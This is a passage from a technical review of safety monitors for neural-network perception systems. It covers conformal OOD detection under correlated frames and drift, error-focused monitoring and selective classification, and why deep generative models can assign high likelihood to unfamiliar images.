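Other rules for combining p-values may catch more out-of-distribution inputs. In *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, Reehorst and Schniter (2025) use a rule in which a score that makes the input look very familiar only slightly offsets one that suggests it is out-of-distribution. In their tests, this rule outperformed the Benjamini–Hochberg rule and several other standard ones.

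### Video frames and new runways

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so 1,000 frames contain much less information than 1,000 independent images. Suppose engineers take 100 calibration frames from each of 10 landings, and all the frames of a landing have the same score. At the 5% level, the detector flags a frame only if at most 49 calibration scores are as high as its own, so a frame from a new landing is flagged only if it scores higher than all 10 calibration landings. If the new landing is familiar, the chance of this is 1 in 11, or 9.1%, which is almost twice the 5% bound.

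The false alarms also come in runs. In this example, most familiar landings would have none, but about one in 11 would have an alarm on every frame. Engineers can restore the guarantee by treating each landing, rather than each frame, as one data point, but then they need at least 19 calibration landings to use a 5% level. Real scores vary somewhat within a landing, so the true effect depends on how strongly the frames' scores are correlated.

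Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, make a similar point about factory cameras that inspect a new type of product. More photographs of the same products don't show how the detector will behave on a product it has never seen. If engineers test *m* independently chosen product types and get no false alarms at all, the lowest upper bound they can claim for a new type, with 95% confidence and no assumptions about the distribution, is

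1 − 0.05^(1/*m*).

A 5% bound therefore needs at least 59 product types, and a 20% bound needs 14. The same formula applies to runways if they are a random sample of the runways where the tool will be used. The runway detector's training set has 22 runways. Even if engineers kept all 22 for calibration and got no false alarms, they could only claim that the average false-alarm rate on new runways is below about 12.7%, and having 6,410 images doesn't change that figure.

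The objects in a single image can also depend on each other. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their boxes may have this problem, and that they took the calibration boxes from images the network had trained on. Their formal guarantee may therefore not apply, although the measured false-alarm rates stayed close to the chosen level.

### Drift after calibration

Exchangeability also fails when conditions change after calibration, such as when a camera lens gets dirty or summer turns to winter. If scores for familiar inputs follow a bell curve and drift upwards by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate of a 5% test rises to 12.6%. With a drift of one standard deviation, it rises to 26%.

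Thai and Nguyen measured such a rise on photographs of industrial products. With four calibration images per product and a 20% level, the false-alarm rate reached 34.1% after they added noise to the test images. In the corresponding tests on a second dataset, the rate stayed below the chosen level. Their calibration method, which leaves out one image at a time, satisfies the conformal guarantee only approximately, so drift may not explain the whole excess.

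Engineers may not want to call these alarms false, because they need to know if a dirty lens makes the runway detector unreliable. They can watch for such changes with a conformal martingale, which combines the p-values of successive inputs into a running score of evidence. One version described by Hennhöfer and colleagues starts at 1 and multiplies the score by 0.5/√*p* for each new input. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the score unchanged, and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so three inputs in a row with a p-value of 0.01 raise it from 1 to 125.

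If each p-value is valid given the earlier ones, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 without a real change is at most 1%. A fixed calibration set does not ensure that the p-values meet this condition. Correlated frames could also push the total past 100 during one unusual but harmless landing.

### What weighting can repair

Engineers who know how conditions have changed can sometimes restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration inputs. The weight *w* of an input is the ratio of how common such inputs are now to how common they were during calibration. The weighted p-value is

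*p* = (*w* of the new input + total *w* of calibration inputs that score at least as high) / (*w* of the new input + total *w* of all calibration inputs).

Suppose engineers calibrated the runway detector with 900 images taken at noon and 100 at dusk, but half of all landings now take place at dusk. Each noon image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each dusk image a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. A new dusk image then scores lower than 20 of the dusk calibration images but higher than all the other calibration images. Without weights, its p-value is 21/1,001, or 2.1%, and the detector flags it. With weights, its p-value is 105/1,005, or 10.4%, and the detector accepts it.

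Weighting reduces the effective sample size. The 1,000 images in this example are equivalent to about 360 equally weighted ones, by the standard formula (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). Engineers usually have to estimate the weights too, for instance by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from recent ones, and the exact guarantee then depends on how good the estimate is. Hennhöfer and colleagues add that the usual proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure no longer applies, so batches of weighted p-values need a different procedure.

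The method also assumes that the calibration data include every condition that now occurs and that only the proportions have changed. If the set contains no foggy images, there are none to give more weight to. Engineers would first have to decide whether the runway detector should accept foggy images, and then collect some.

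## The case for detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Whether the runway detector should accept foggy images depends partly on how often it finds the runway in them, which an OOD detector doesn't measure. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge monitors by the errors they stop. By this argument, unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error, because a monitor exists to keep wrong outputs from reaching the rest of the system.

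### Four kinds of input

If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to input *x* and Ω(*x*) is the right answer, the model scope is

*D* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}.

A perfect error monitor rejects every input outside this set and accepts every input in it. A perfect OOD detector rejects every OOD input and accepts the rest, with these results:

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Accepts a correct answer | Accepts an error |
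| OOD | Rejects a correct answer | Rejects an error |

A detector that rejects only unfamiliar inputs lets through the model's errors on familiar ones, which makes the system less safe. It also rejects unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right, so the user loses good answers and the system is less available. Guérin and colleagues found examples of both kinds of input with a ResNet-34 network trained on CIFAR-10. The network misclassified an unaltered test photograph of a frog, and it recognised a cat in a photograph brightened by a factor of 4.

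Brightened photographs also show how hard it is to say where OOD begins. The network's accuracy was 93.7% on unaltered test images and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. These figures don't show at what brightness an image stops being familiar. The boundary is clear for images of unknown classes, and rejecting one always prevents an error because the correct answer isn't among the network's options.

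The table uses those accuracies to show the results of applying a perfect OOD detector to 10,000 unaltered test images and 10,000 OOD images. In every row, the detector also accepts the 630 unaltered images that the network misclassifies.

| OOD images | Correct answers rejected | Errors rejected | Share of all errors rejected | Share of rejections that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness factor 2 | 8,040 | 1,960 | 76% | 20% |
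| Brightness factor 3 | 5,520 | 4,480 | 88% | 45% |
| Brightness factor 4 | 3,790 | 6,210 | 91% | 62% |
| Unknown classes | 0 | 10,000 | 94% | 100% |

A perfect OOD detector, with an AUROC of 1, stops 94% of the network's errors when half of the images come from unknown classes. If only 10 images in 10,000 did, the network would misclassify those 10 and about 629 of the other 9,990. The same detector would then stop 10 of about 639 errors, or 1.6%.

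### What happens with real benchmarks

Guérin and colleagues tested the argument on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number dataset SVHN. They paired each with nine OOD sets: three with unknown classes, three with altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and three with adversarial attacks. With two networks per dataset, this gave 54 scenarios.

They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by checking which dataset each image came from. Across the 18 scenarios with unknown classes, it missed a median of more than 7% of errors. In the scenarios with altered images or attacks, it missed larger shares and also rejected many correct answers. A developer who reported perfect OOD detection in these scenarios would give a false impression of safety.

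They then compared six real monitors, including Mahalanobis distance, the highest class probability and Outside-the-Box, the older method that checks only whether an input falls inside a box. The ranking depended on whether they counted errors or OOD images. Outside-the-Box clearly rejected the largest share of errors, but it didn't stand out on OOD images. The benefit of ReAct, which clips unusually large activations before computing a score, was also easier to see in the error results. An engineer who chose a monitor from an OOD leaderboard might therefore choose the wrong one.

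The comparison favored the monitors because every method except Outside-the-Box was given the threshold that best balanced errors caught against correct answers kept, which an operator could not know in advance. Its pairwise significance tests show that one monitor beats another, but not by how much. Later work such as *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) assesses error detection and out-of-distribution detection together.

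### Fitting the monitor to correct answers only

Engineers usually fit an OOD detector to the whole training set, including images the network misclassifies. This is a mistake for an error monitor because it treats known failures as examples of safe inputs. For example, Guérin and colleagues' ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images.

Even so few images can matter to a box method, because a box extends to the most extreme value it contains. Suppose a feature lies between 2 and 5 for all correctly classified images of a class, and one misclassified image has a value of 11. Including that image raises the box's upper limit from 5 to 11, and the monitor will accept every value in between.

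With the misclassified images left out, a simple box monitor caught an average of 77% of errors across the 54 scenarios, up from 75%. The share of its rejections that were errors fell slightly, by a statistically significant amount, but still rounded to 68%. Leaving the images out takes almost no extra work, but it would probably help less with a method based on averages, because 127 images out of 50,000 have little influence on an average.

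### Selective classification

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer dates back to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Researchers now call it selective classification, and they describe the result with two numbers:

coverage = (inputs accepted) / (all inputs)

selective risk = (errors among accepted inputs) / (inputs accepted).

If a classifier accepts 800 of 1,000 images and gets 20 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2.5%. Raising the confidence required to accept an image usually lowers both. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold, so a user can see how many images the classifier would have to reject to reach a given error rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes between maximising coverage at a fixed risk and minimising risk at a fixed coverage as ways to pick a point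 on the curve.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, fix the risk. Their method sorts a labelled sample by the network's highest class probability, then searches for the threshold that accepts the most images while an upper bound on the error rate stays below the target. If the network makes *k* errors on *m* accepted images, the bound *b* is the error rate at which so few errors would have a probability of only *δ*:

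sum over *j* from 0 to *k* of C(*m*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)^(*m*−*j*) = *δ*,

where C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* images from *m*. With no errors at all, this reduces to *b* = 1 − *δ*^(1/*m*), the formula that limited what 22 runways could prove.

The table gives coverage and error on separate test images for two target error rates.

| Dataset | Accepted, 2% target | Measured error | Accepted, 5% target | Measured error |
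|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 1.5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.3% | 1.9% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet | 25.9% | 1.6% | 48.8% | 4.7% |

These measurements are better evidence than the stated guarantee. For a 1% target on CIFAR-10, the network made about 31 errors on roughly 3,911 accepted images in the sample used to set the threshold. At the 99.9% confidence that Geifman and El-Yaniv chose, the formula gives an error bound of about 1.3%, or 1.5% after the method divides *δ* among the 13 steps of its search, but they report a bound of 0.99%. The measured error on the test images was 0.92%.

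The same network was right on 93.5% of CIFAR-10 images, so a monitor that ranked every correct answer above every error could have accepted 94.5% of them at a 1% error rate. The actual monitor accepted 78.6%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) attributes such gaps to several causes, including noisy labels, limited model capacity and poor ranking. Recalibrating the confidence scores helps little because it rarely changes their order. Scores that use the network's features can narrow the gap more by reordering the predictions.

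### Training a second network to predict errors

A network's highest class probability is often a poor guide to its errors because it can be high for a wrong class. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) proposes using the probability that the network gives to the true class instead. If the network gives 0.9 to a wrong class, the true class gets at most 0.1. The network's answer is always right when the true class has a probability above 1/2, and always wrong when it has less than 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. Between those limits, the answer can be right or wrong.

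Nobody knows the true class of a new input, so the probability the classifier assigns to that class has to be estimated. Corbière and colleagues freeze the trained classifier and attach a second network, ConfidNet, to the features just before its output. ConfidNet learns from labelled training images to predict the true-class probability. They then fine-tune a copy of the feature layers for ConfidNet, which leaves the classifier's own answers unchanged.

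Using ConfidNet instead of the highest class probability raised the area under the precision-recall curve for errors from 45.4% to 49.9% on CIFAR-10, from 72.0% to 73.7% on CIFAR-100, and from 37.7% to 57.4% for a small network on handwritten digits. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 barely changed, from 0.915 to 0.921. The gains are consistent but mostly modest. The test images came from the same datasets as the training images.

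*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) goes further and trains the classifier and its rejection rule together for a chosen coverage. The network can then specialise in the inputs it will accept, but engineers can't add this method to a finished model as they can ConfidNet.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Selective risk ignores the value of the correct answers that a monitor rejects. An overlapping team, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore score each outcome twice, once for safety (*S*) and once for progress with the mission (*M*). Averaged over a test set, their three metrics are

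safety gain = *S*(with monitor) − *S*(without monitor)

residual hazard = *S*(perfect model) − *S*(with monitor)

availability cost = *M*(without monitor) − *M*(with monitor).

If all errors are equally harmful and all correct answers equally useful, each of these measures is a share of all inputs. Safety gain is the share the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects, residual hazard is the share the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts, and availability cost is the share the model gets right and the monitor rejects. Safety gain and residual hazard then add up to the model's error rate.

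Suppose a runway detector gets 40 of 900 familiar images wrong and 60 of 100 unfamiliar ones wrong. The imperfect error predictor in the table rejects 80 of those 100 errors, along with 120 correct answers.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Perfect OOD detector | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Imperfect error predictor | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
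| Perfect error monitor | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject everything | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

The error predictor leaves half as much hazard as the perfect OOD detector but loses three times as many answers. Which is better depends on how much worse an error is than a lost answer.

The metrics can show that a monitor is useless. Guerin and colleagues gave a small CIFAR-10 classifier a monitor based on the classifier's own features and tested it on ordinary and re-lit images. The safety gain was 0.074, the residual hazard 0.251 and the availability cost 0.154. The monitor therefore rejected 22.8% of the images, and the classifier had misclassified about 32.5% of those. It had also misclassified 32.5% of all the images, so rejecting images at random would have worked equally well.

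Evaluating a monitor by detection errors can also be misleading. In a driving simulator, Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that stopped the car when a pedestrian detector's images or outputs looked suspicious. Measured by detection errors, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.187 and an availability cost of only 0.065. Over 53 simulated drives, it prevented half of the accidents but reduced the time the car spent moving by 80%, because a single alarm ended the drive.

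In their drone example, a false alarm can itself cause harm. If the monitor rejects a safe landing site, the drone may have to open its parachute above a road. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when judged by the sites it wrongly accepted, but 0.108 when judged by where the drone would have landed. Wrong outputs are only a proxy for harm, though a closer one than unfamiliar inputs.

### Errors that nobody has seen yet

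People who prefer to reject unfamiliar inputs reply that an error predictor has to learn from errors, and a good network makes few on its training data. Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on held-out images instead. For the small digit network, the area under its precision-recall curve fell from 57.3% to 33.4%, because the held-out set was small and contained no more errors than the training set. The result improved slightly on CIFAR-100, where the classifier was right on 95.6% of training images but only 66.0% of held-out ones.

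Predicting the true-class probability reduces this problem. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) explains that this probability carries more information than a "right" or "wrong" label, which helps when errors are rare. But it doesn't help with kinds of error that never occurred in training. If every runway in the training set was dry, ConfidNet would have no examples of glare misleading the detector, and it might be confident about the wet runway for the same reasons as the detector.

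The guarantee in selective classification has the same limit, because it assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) uses a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway to argue that an uncertainty estimate is another model output, so it can also be wrong on a novel input. He wants a separate OOD check to decide whether the estimate can be trusted, and requires that engineers build it without labelled OOD examples.

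Valentin still doesn't want to reject everything new. A network trained without eagles should have no trouble with a photograph that has an eagle in one corner, even though the photograph could not have come from its training set. He counts an input as in-distribution if it has a right answer, models retrained in slightly different ways agree closely on it, and their uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. This definition brings his OOD check close to the model scope, but the check relies on agreement between models, so it can fail when they share a mistake.

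Evidence is mixed on whether errors on familiar inputs can stand in for unfamiliar inputs when setting a detection threshold. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) found that misclassified familiar images could serve as a cautious substitute for OOD images. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested thresholds for 24 monitors against nine threats, including unknown classes, blur and adversarial attacks. Thresholds worked best when the researchers tuned them on familiar images plus examples of the same threat, and they conclude that engineers can't expect comparable results without knowing the threat in advance. Without those examples, tuning on familiar images alone was a better choice than adding examples of the other eight threats.

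These results also weaken the case for OOD detectors, since the methods Dang and colleagues tested included Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box. An engineer can set an OOD threshold without seeing any errors, but that threshold may then do poorly at stopping them.

Guérin and colleagues can also answer that they propose a way to evaluate monitors and don't require them to be trained on errors. They fitted all six of their monitors without examples of unsafe inputs. Engineers could likewise fit a detector to familiar runways and then count the errors it stops on labelled images of fog or rain. The objection therefore applies mainly to trained error predictors. But this evaluation needs labelled images of each condition, and engineers won't have collected any for conditions they didn't anticipate.

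*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, a paper from 2023, concludes that the best strategy has to trade off catching misclassified inputs against separating familiar inputs from OOD ones. In the brightness figures, rejecting every image brightened by a factor of 2 loses 8,040 correct answers to stop 1,960 errors, or about 4.1 correct answers for each error. This is worthwhile if an error does more than 4.1 times as much harm as a lost answer, which may well be true in a landing aid if the pilot can safely go around. An engineer who has no labelled images of a condition can't calculate this ratio, and has to decide whether to reject such images without knowing how many correct answers will be lost.

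## Whether high likelihood means familiar data

An engineer who has no labelled images of fog might still hope to reject foggy images because they are rare in the training data. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a density model to the training inputs and rejecting the network's answer wherever the density is low, because the network has probably seen too few examples there to learn the right one. Deep generative models can compute this density, called the likelihood, for a whole image, so engineers no longer have to choose features first.

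Bishop's approach fails if unfamiliar images can have a high likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found this with several kinds of generative model and several pairs of datasets (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018). Later researchers called the problem the likelihood paradox.

### House numbers under a model of photographs

Most of the 2018 experiments used Glow, which is a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network *f* that turns an image *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*) of the same length. Training adjusts the network so that these numbers follow a simple distribution *p*_z, usually a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood of an image is then

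log *p*(*x*) = log *p*_z(*f*(*x*)) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|.

The last term, called the volume term, measures how much the network stretches the space around *x*.

The table gives average likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
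|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of likelihoods for house numbers is shifted upwards, so outliers don't explain the gap. Glow trained on CelebA, a set of faces, also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. When trained on ImageNet, it gave house numbers a much higher likelihood than ImageNet images, and the two CIFAR sets a modestly higher one.

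The paradox also occurred with PixelCNN, which predicts pixels one after another, and with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. But it doesn't occur when the datasets are swapped. Glow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, as Bishop would have expected.

Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models gave nearly identical results. Of the inputs they tried on the CIFAR-10 model, images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

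### Same average, smaller variance

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and house numbers still had a higher likelihood than photographs. They tested this because the volume term had seemed to be the cause. It had been much higher for house numbers than for photographs, while the Gaussian term had been slightly lower, as it should be.

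This simpler version allowed a mathematical analysis. They approximated log *p* around a central image *x*₀ with a second-order expansion. If the training data *P* and the unfamiliar data *Q* both have *x*₀ as their average, the first-order terms cancel and

(average of log *p* on *Q*) − (average of log *p* on *P*) ≈ ½ Tr[*H*(Σ_Q − Σ_P)].

*H* is the matrix of second derivatives of log *p* at *x*₀, and Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariances of the two datasets. When they inserted the measured variances of the three colour channels, the right-hand side became

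(12.3*a*₁² + 6.5*a*₂² + 14.5*a*₃²) / 2σ²,

where the *a*'s depend on the network's weights and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian. Squares can't be negative, so the analysis predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever weights the training produces, apart from degenerate cases. Swapping the datasets reverses the sign, which explains why the paradox occurs in only one direction.

Nalisnick and colleagues summarise this by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. When they tested the idea by making images greyer, which reduces the variance, the likelihood of both datasets rose. The ranking of the datasets by likelihood under the ImageNet model also matched their variances. But the expansion is crude, and the result applies only to flows with a constant volume term, so it doesn't establish why ordinary Glow or PixelCNN behaves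 the same way.

This result is worrying for a runway detector because fog pulls an image's pixel values towards one shade, much as greying does. A density detector might therefore rate a foggy runway as more familiar than a clear one, although the greying experiment did not include real fog.

### Typical sets

A likelihood can also be too high to be typical of the training data. In 1,000 dimensions, for example, draws from a Gaussian almost never land near its mean, where the density is highest. The log density of a standard Gaussian in *d* dimensions is

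log *p*(*x*) = −(*d*/2) log 2π − ‖*x*‖²/2.

At the mean, the last term is zero. For a typical draw, ‖*x*‖² is about *d*, because it is a sum of *d* squares that each average 1. With *d* = 1,000, the log-density is therefore about 500 nats higher at the mean than at a typical draw, which is a factor of about e⁵⁰⁰ in density. But nearly all draws lie between 29 and 34 units from the mean, because the region close to the mean has so little volume.

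Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that the paradox has the same cause. They pointed out that the CIFAR-10 model never generates anything that looks like a house number, despite the high likelihood it gives them. A distribution's typical set contains the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to its average value, the entropy. They proposed flagging inputs outside this set, whether their likelihood is too low or too high. For a batch of *M* inputs, their detector score is

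|(1/*M*) × (sum of −log *p*(*x*ₘ)) − *Ĥ*|,

where *Ĥ* is the average of −log *p* over the training images. They set the threshold by resampling batches from held-out familiar images and taking the 99th percentile of the scores.

The table shows how many batches of unfamiliar images the test flagged. The test wrongly flagged at most 5% of familiar batches. NotMNIST is a set of printed letters.

| Training data and model | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
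|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Glow | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, Glow | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| FashionMNIST, Glow | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST, Glow | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST, PixelCNN | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| FashionMNIST, VAE | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The test works on the best-known failures if it has enough images. But a landing aid has to assess each image on its own, and ten neighbouring video frames don't count as ten independent draws. Unfamiliar images can also have a typical likelihood, as printed letters did under PixelCNN and both CIFAR sets did under Glow trained on faces. In those cases no threshold on the likelihood can separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

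Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on which quantity people choose to measure. The mean of the Gaussian is atypical in its distance from the centre, but the average of its 1,000 coordinates is 0, which is the expected value for a random draw. The point whose coordinates are all 1 is at a typical distance from the centre, √1,000, but its average coordinate is 1, about 32 standard deviations from the expected value. Likelihood is only one of many quantities people could measure, and fog is not guaranteed to differ from clear air in likelihood.

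### Simple images and entropy

Typicality doesn't explain why house numbers in particular get a high likelihood. Serrà and colleagues (2020) related the likelihood to the complexity of the input, which they measured with image compressors such as PNG. Simple images, which compress well, tend to get a high likelihood whether or not they resemble the training data. This fits the result for constant images, which are the simplest of all.

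Entropy describes the same effect for whole datasets. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. The average log-likelihood on any dataset equals minus its entropy minus its divergence from the model, which measures how badly the model fits it. Subtracting the result for the unfamiliar data *Q* from the result for the training data *P* gives

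(average of log *p* on *P*) − (average of log *p* on *Q*) = *D*(*Q*‖*p*) − *D*(*P*‖*p*) + *H*(*Q*) − *H*(*P*),

where *D* is the divergence and *H* the entropy. A density detector needs this difference to be positive. It can be negative even if the model fits the training data perfectly, provided that the training data have much higher entropy than the unfamiliar data.

Suppose familiar inputs come from *P*, a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, unfamiliar inputs come from *Q*, the same Gaussian with half the standard deviation, and the model equals *P* exactly. The entropy of *P* is 1,000 × ln 2 ≈ 693 nats higher than that of *Q*, and the divergence of *Q* from the model is 318 nats. The model therefore assigns unfamiliar inputs a log-likelihood that is on average 375 nats higher than that of familiar ones, even though it has no error.

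The identity is always true, but it predicts the paradox for a new dataset only if we know how badly the model fits that dataset. Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to images of house numbers before giving them to Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC of the raw likelihood rose steadily with the noise and approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This supports the entropy explanation, but the noise probably also made the model fit the images worse, so the experiment doesn't separate the two terms.

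### The design of the flow

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) looked for the cause in the networks, especially in flows with coupling layers, such as Glow and RealNVP. A coupling layer splits the values of an image into two halves, leaves one half unchanged and uses it to compute how to scale and shift the other. It can do this well by predicting pixels from their neighbours, which also works on images of house numbers because their neighbouring pixels are similar too. According to Kim and Yoon, changing how the layers split the image reduced the problem.

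But coupling layers can't be the whole cause. PixelCNN and VAEs don't use them, and neither does ResFlow, the flow in Kim and Yoon's main experiments. ResFlow's raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.026 for house numbers against CIFAR-10, so a random house number had a higher likelihood than a random photograph about 97% of the time.

The paradox also occurs outside image recognition. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed it in speech synthesis models they wanted to use to detect mispronounced sounds. They attribute it to deep generative models' shared bias towards low-level structure. A better flow design may therefore reduce it, but the evidence doesn't suggest that a better design would eliminate the paradox.

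### Small errors and thin regions

If the process behind CIFAR-10 could never produce a house number, the true density of house numbers would be zero and a perfect model would reject all of them. The paradox could then come only from estimation error, which Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath discussed in 2021. Kim and Yoon cite the same paper for the point that the paradox can arise even with a perfect estimate. The two claims are compatible because the training distribution in the Gaussian example does cover the unfamiliar inputs.

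Glow's figures suggest that the error could be far too small to notice. On house numbers, the Glow model trained on SVHN averages 2.057 bits per dimension and the one trained on CIFAR-10 averages 2.389, a difference of about 1,020 bits per image. If a perfect model of CIFAR-10 were mixed with the SVHN model, and the SVHN model had a weight of 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ (about 10⁻³⁰⁷), the mixture would give house numbers at least as high an average log-likelihood as the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 does.

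The mixture would practically never generate a house number, and its likelihood for photographs would be the same as before to hundreds of decimal places. Training raises the likelihood of the photographs, and removing an error this small would barely raise it. More photographs would not help much either.

A region that holds little probability can have a high density only if its volume is tiny, because density is probability divided by volume. Kamkari and colleagues (2024) use this geometry to explain how simple images can combine high density with little probability. Their explanation relies on local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which an image can vary and remain the same kind of image. Simple images have few such directions, so they fill a very thin region. If a region is ten times thinner than another in 100 directions, its volume is 10¹⁰⁰ times smaller. It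 could then hold 10⁵⁰ times less probability and still be 10⁵⁰ times as dense.

Small variance, low complexity, low entropy and low intrinsic dimension are all measures of how little of the image space the unfamiliar images fill, so evidence for one of these explanations usually supports the others. Estimation error explains why a model gives that small region any probability at all.

### Density ranks depend on coordinates

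Le Lan and Dinh (2021) raised a more basic objection in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*. An input's density depends on the coordinates used to describe it, but whether the input is familiar should not.

One dimension is enough to prove this. Let *X* follow a standard Gaussian with density φ and cumulative distribution Φ, and describe each input by *U* = Φ(*X*) instead, a number between 0 and 1. Every value of *X* corresponds to exactly one value of *U*, so the change loses no information. The density of *U* is the density of *X* divided by the slope of the map:

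*p*_U(*u*) = φ(*x*) / Φ′(*x*) = φ(*x*) / φ(*x*) = 1.

In the original coordinate, the density is 0.399 at *x* = 0 and about 3,000 times lower at *x* = 4. In the new coordinate, both inputs have a density of exactly 1, so no density threshold can separate them.

A map with slope φ(*x*)² reverses the order, because the new density is φ(*x*) / φ(*x*)² = 1/φ(*x*). This is about 2.5 at *x* = 0 and about 7,500 at *x* = 4, so the rarest inputs now have the highest density. In all three cases, the density model matches the true density exactly.

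Image software routinely changes coordinates, for instance when it applies a brightness curve. Suppose it replaces each pixel value *b*, between 0 and 1, with its square. This divides the density by 2*b* for each value. The log-density of a uniformly dark image at 0.1 then rises by ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats per value relative to that of a uniformly bright image at 0.9, or about 6,750 nats over 3,072 values. The log-likelihood gap between house numbers and photographs under Glow was only about 2,290 nats.

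Density methods work well in many ordinary cases, and engineers don't choose coordinates to defeat their own detector. Even so, the detector's success depends partly on the choice of coordinates and not only on the data. Li and colleagues point out that a ratio of two densities avoids this problem. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input is OOD rises with *p*(*x*|OOD)/*p*(*x*). A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same slope, so the ratio stays the same. But calculating it requires a density for the unfamiliar inputs, which engineers usually don't have.

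### Repairs and what they assume

Ren and colleagues (2019) replaced the unknown density with that of a background model, which they trained on a perturbed version of the original data. Their score is the likelihood ratio

log *p*(*x*) − log *p*_background(*x*),

and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. The method assumes that the perturbation destroys what makes the training data distinctive and keeps everything else. For runway images, engineers would have to decide whether haze belongs to the background. If it does, the ratio will tend to cancel the effect they wanted to detect.

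The complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues uses a compressor instead of a second model. If *L*(*x*) is the length of the compressed image in bits, the score is

−log₂ *p*(*x*) − *L*(*x*),

and a high value suggests an unfamiliar input. Suppose a house number costs 2.4 bits per dimension under the model and 3.5 with the compressor, while a photograph costs 3.5 and 5. The scores are −1.1 and −1.5, so the house number now looks less familiar. This works if the compressor's idea of complexity accounts for the differences in likelihood that have nothing to do with familiarity. The typicality test makes a different assumption, that unfamiliar images have an unusual likelihood in one direction or the other.

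Kim and Yoon's own method, SPEM, adds more noise to images that look less familiar, which raises their entropy. A ResNet-152 network pretrained on ImageNet computes features for the new image and for all the training images. Let λ be the highest cosine similarity between the new image and any training image, which is 1 when their features point in the same direction. SPEM then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

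(1 − λ) × 0.4

to the image and uses the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image as the score. An image with λ = 0.95 gets noise of 0.02, and one with λ = 0.6 gets noise of 0.16.

The table gives the AUROC of these scores with ResFlow. Each column heading lists the training data first and the unfamiliar data second. The typicality row uses the entropy version of the score.

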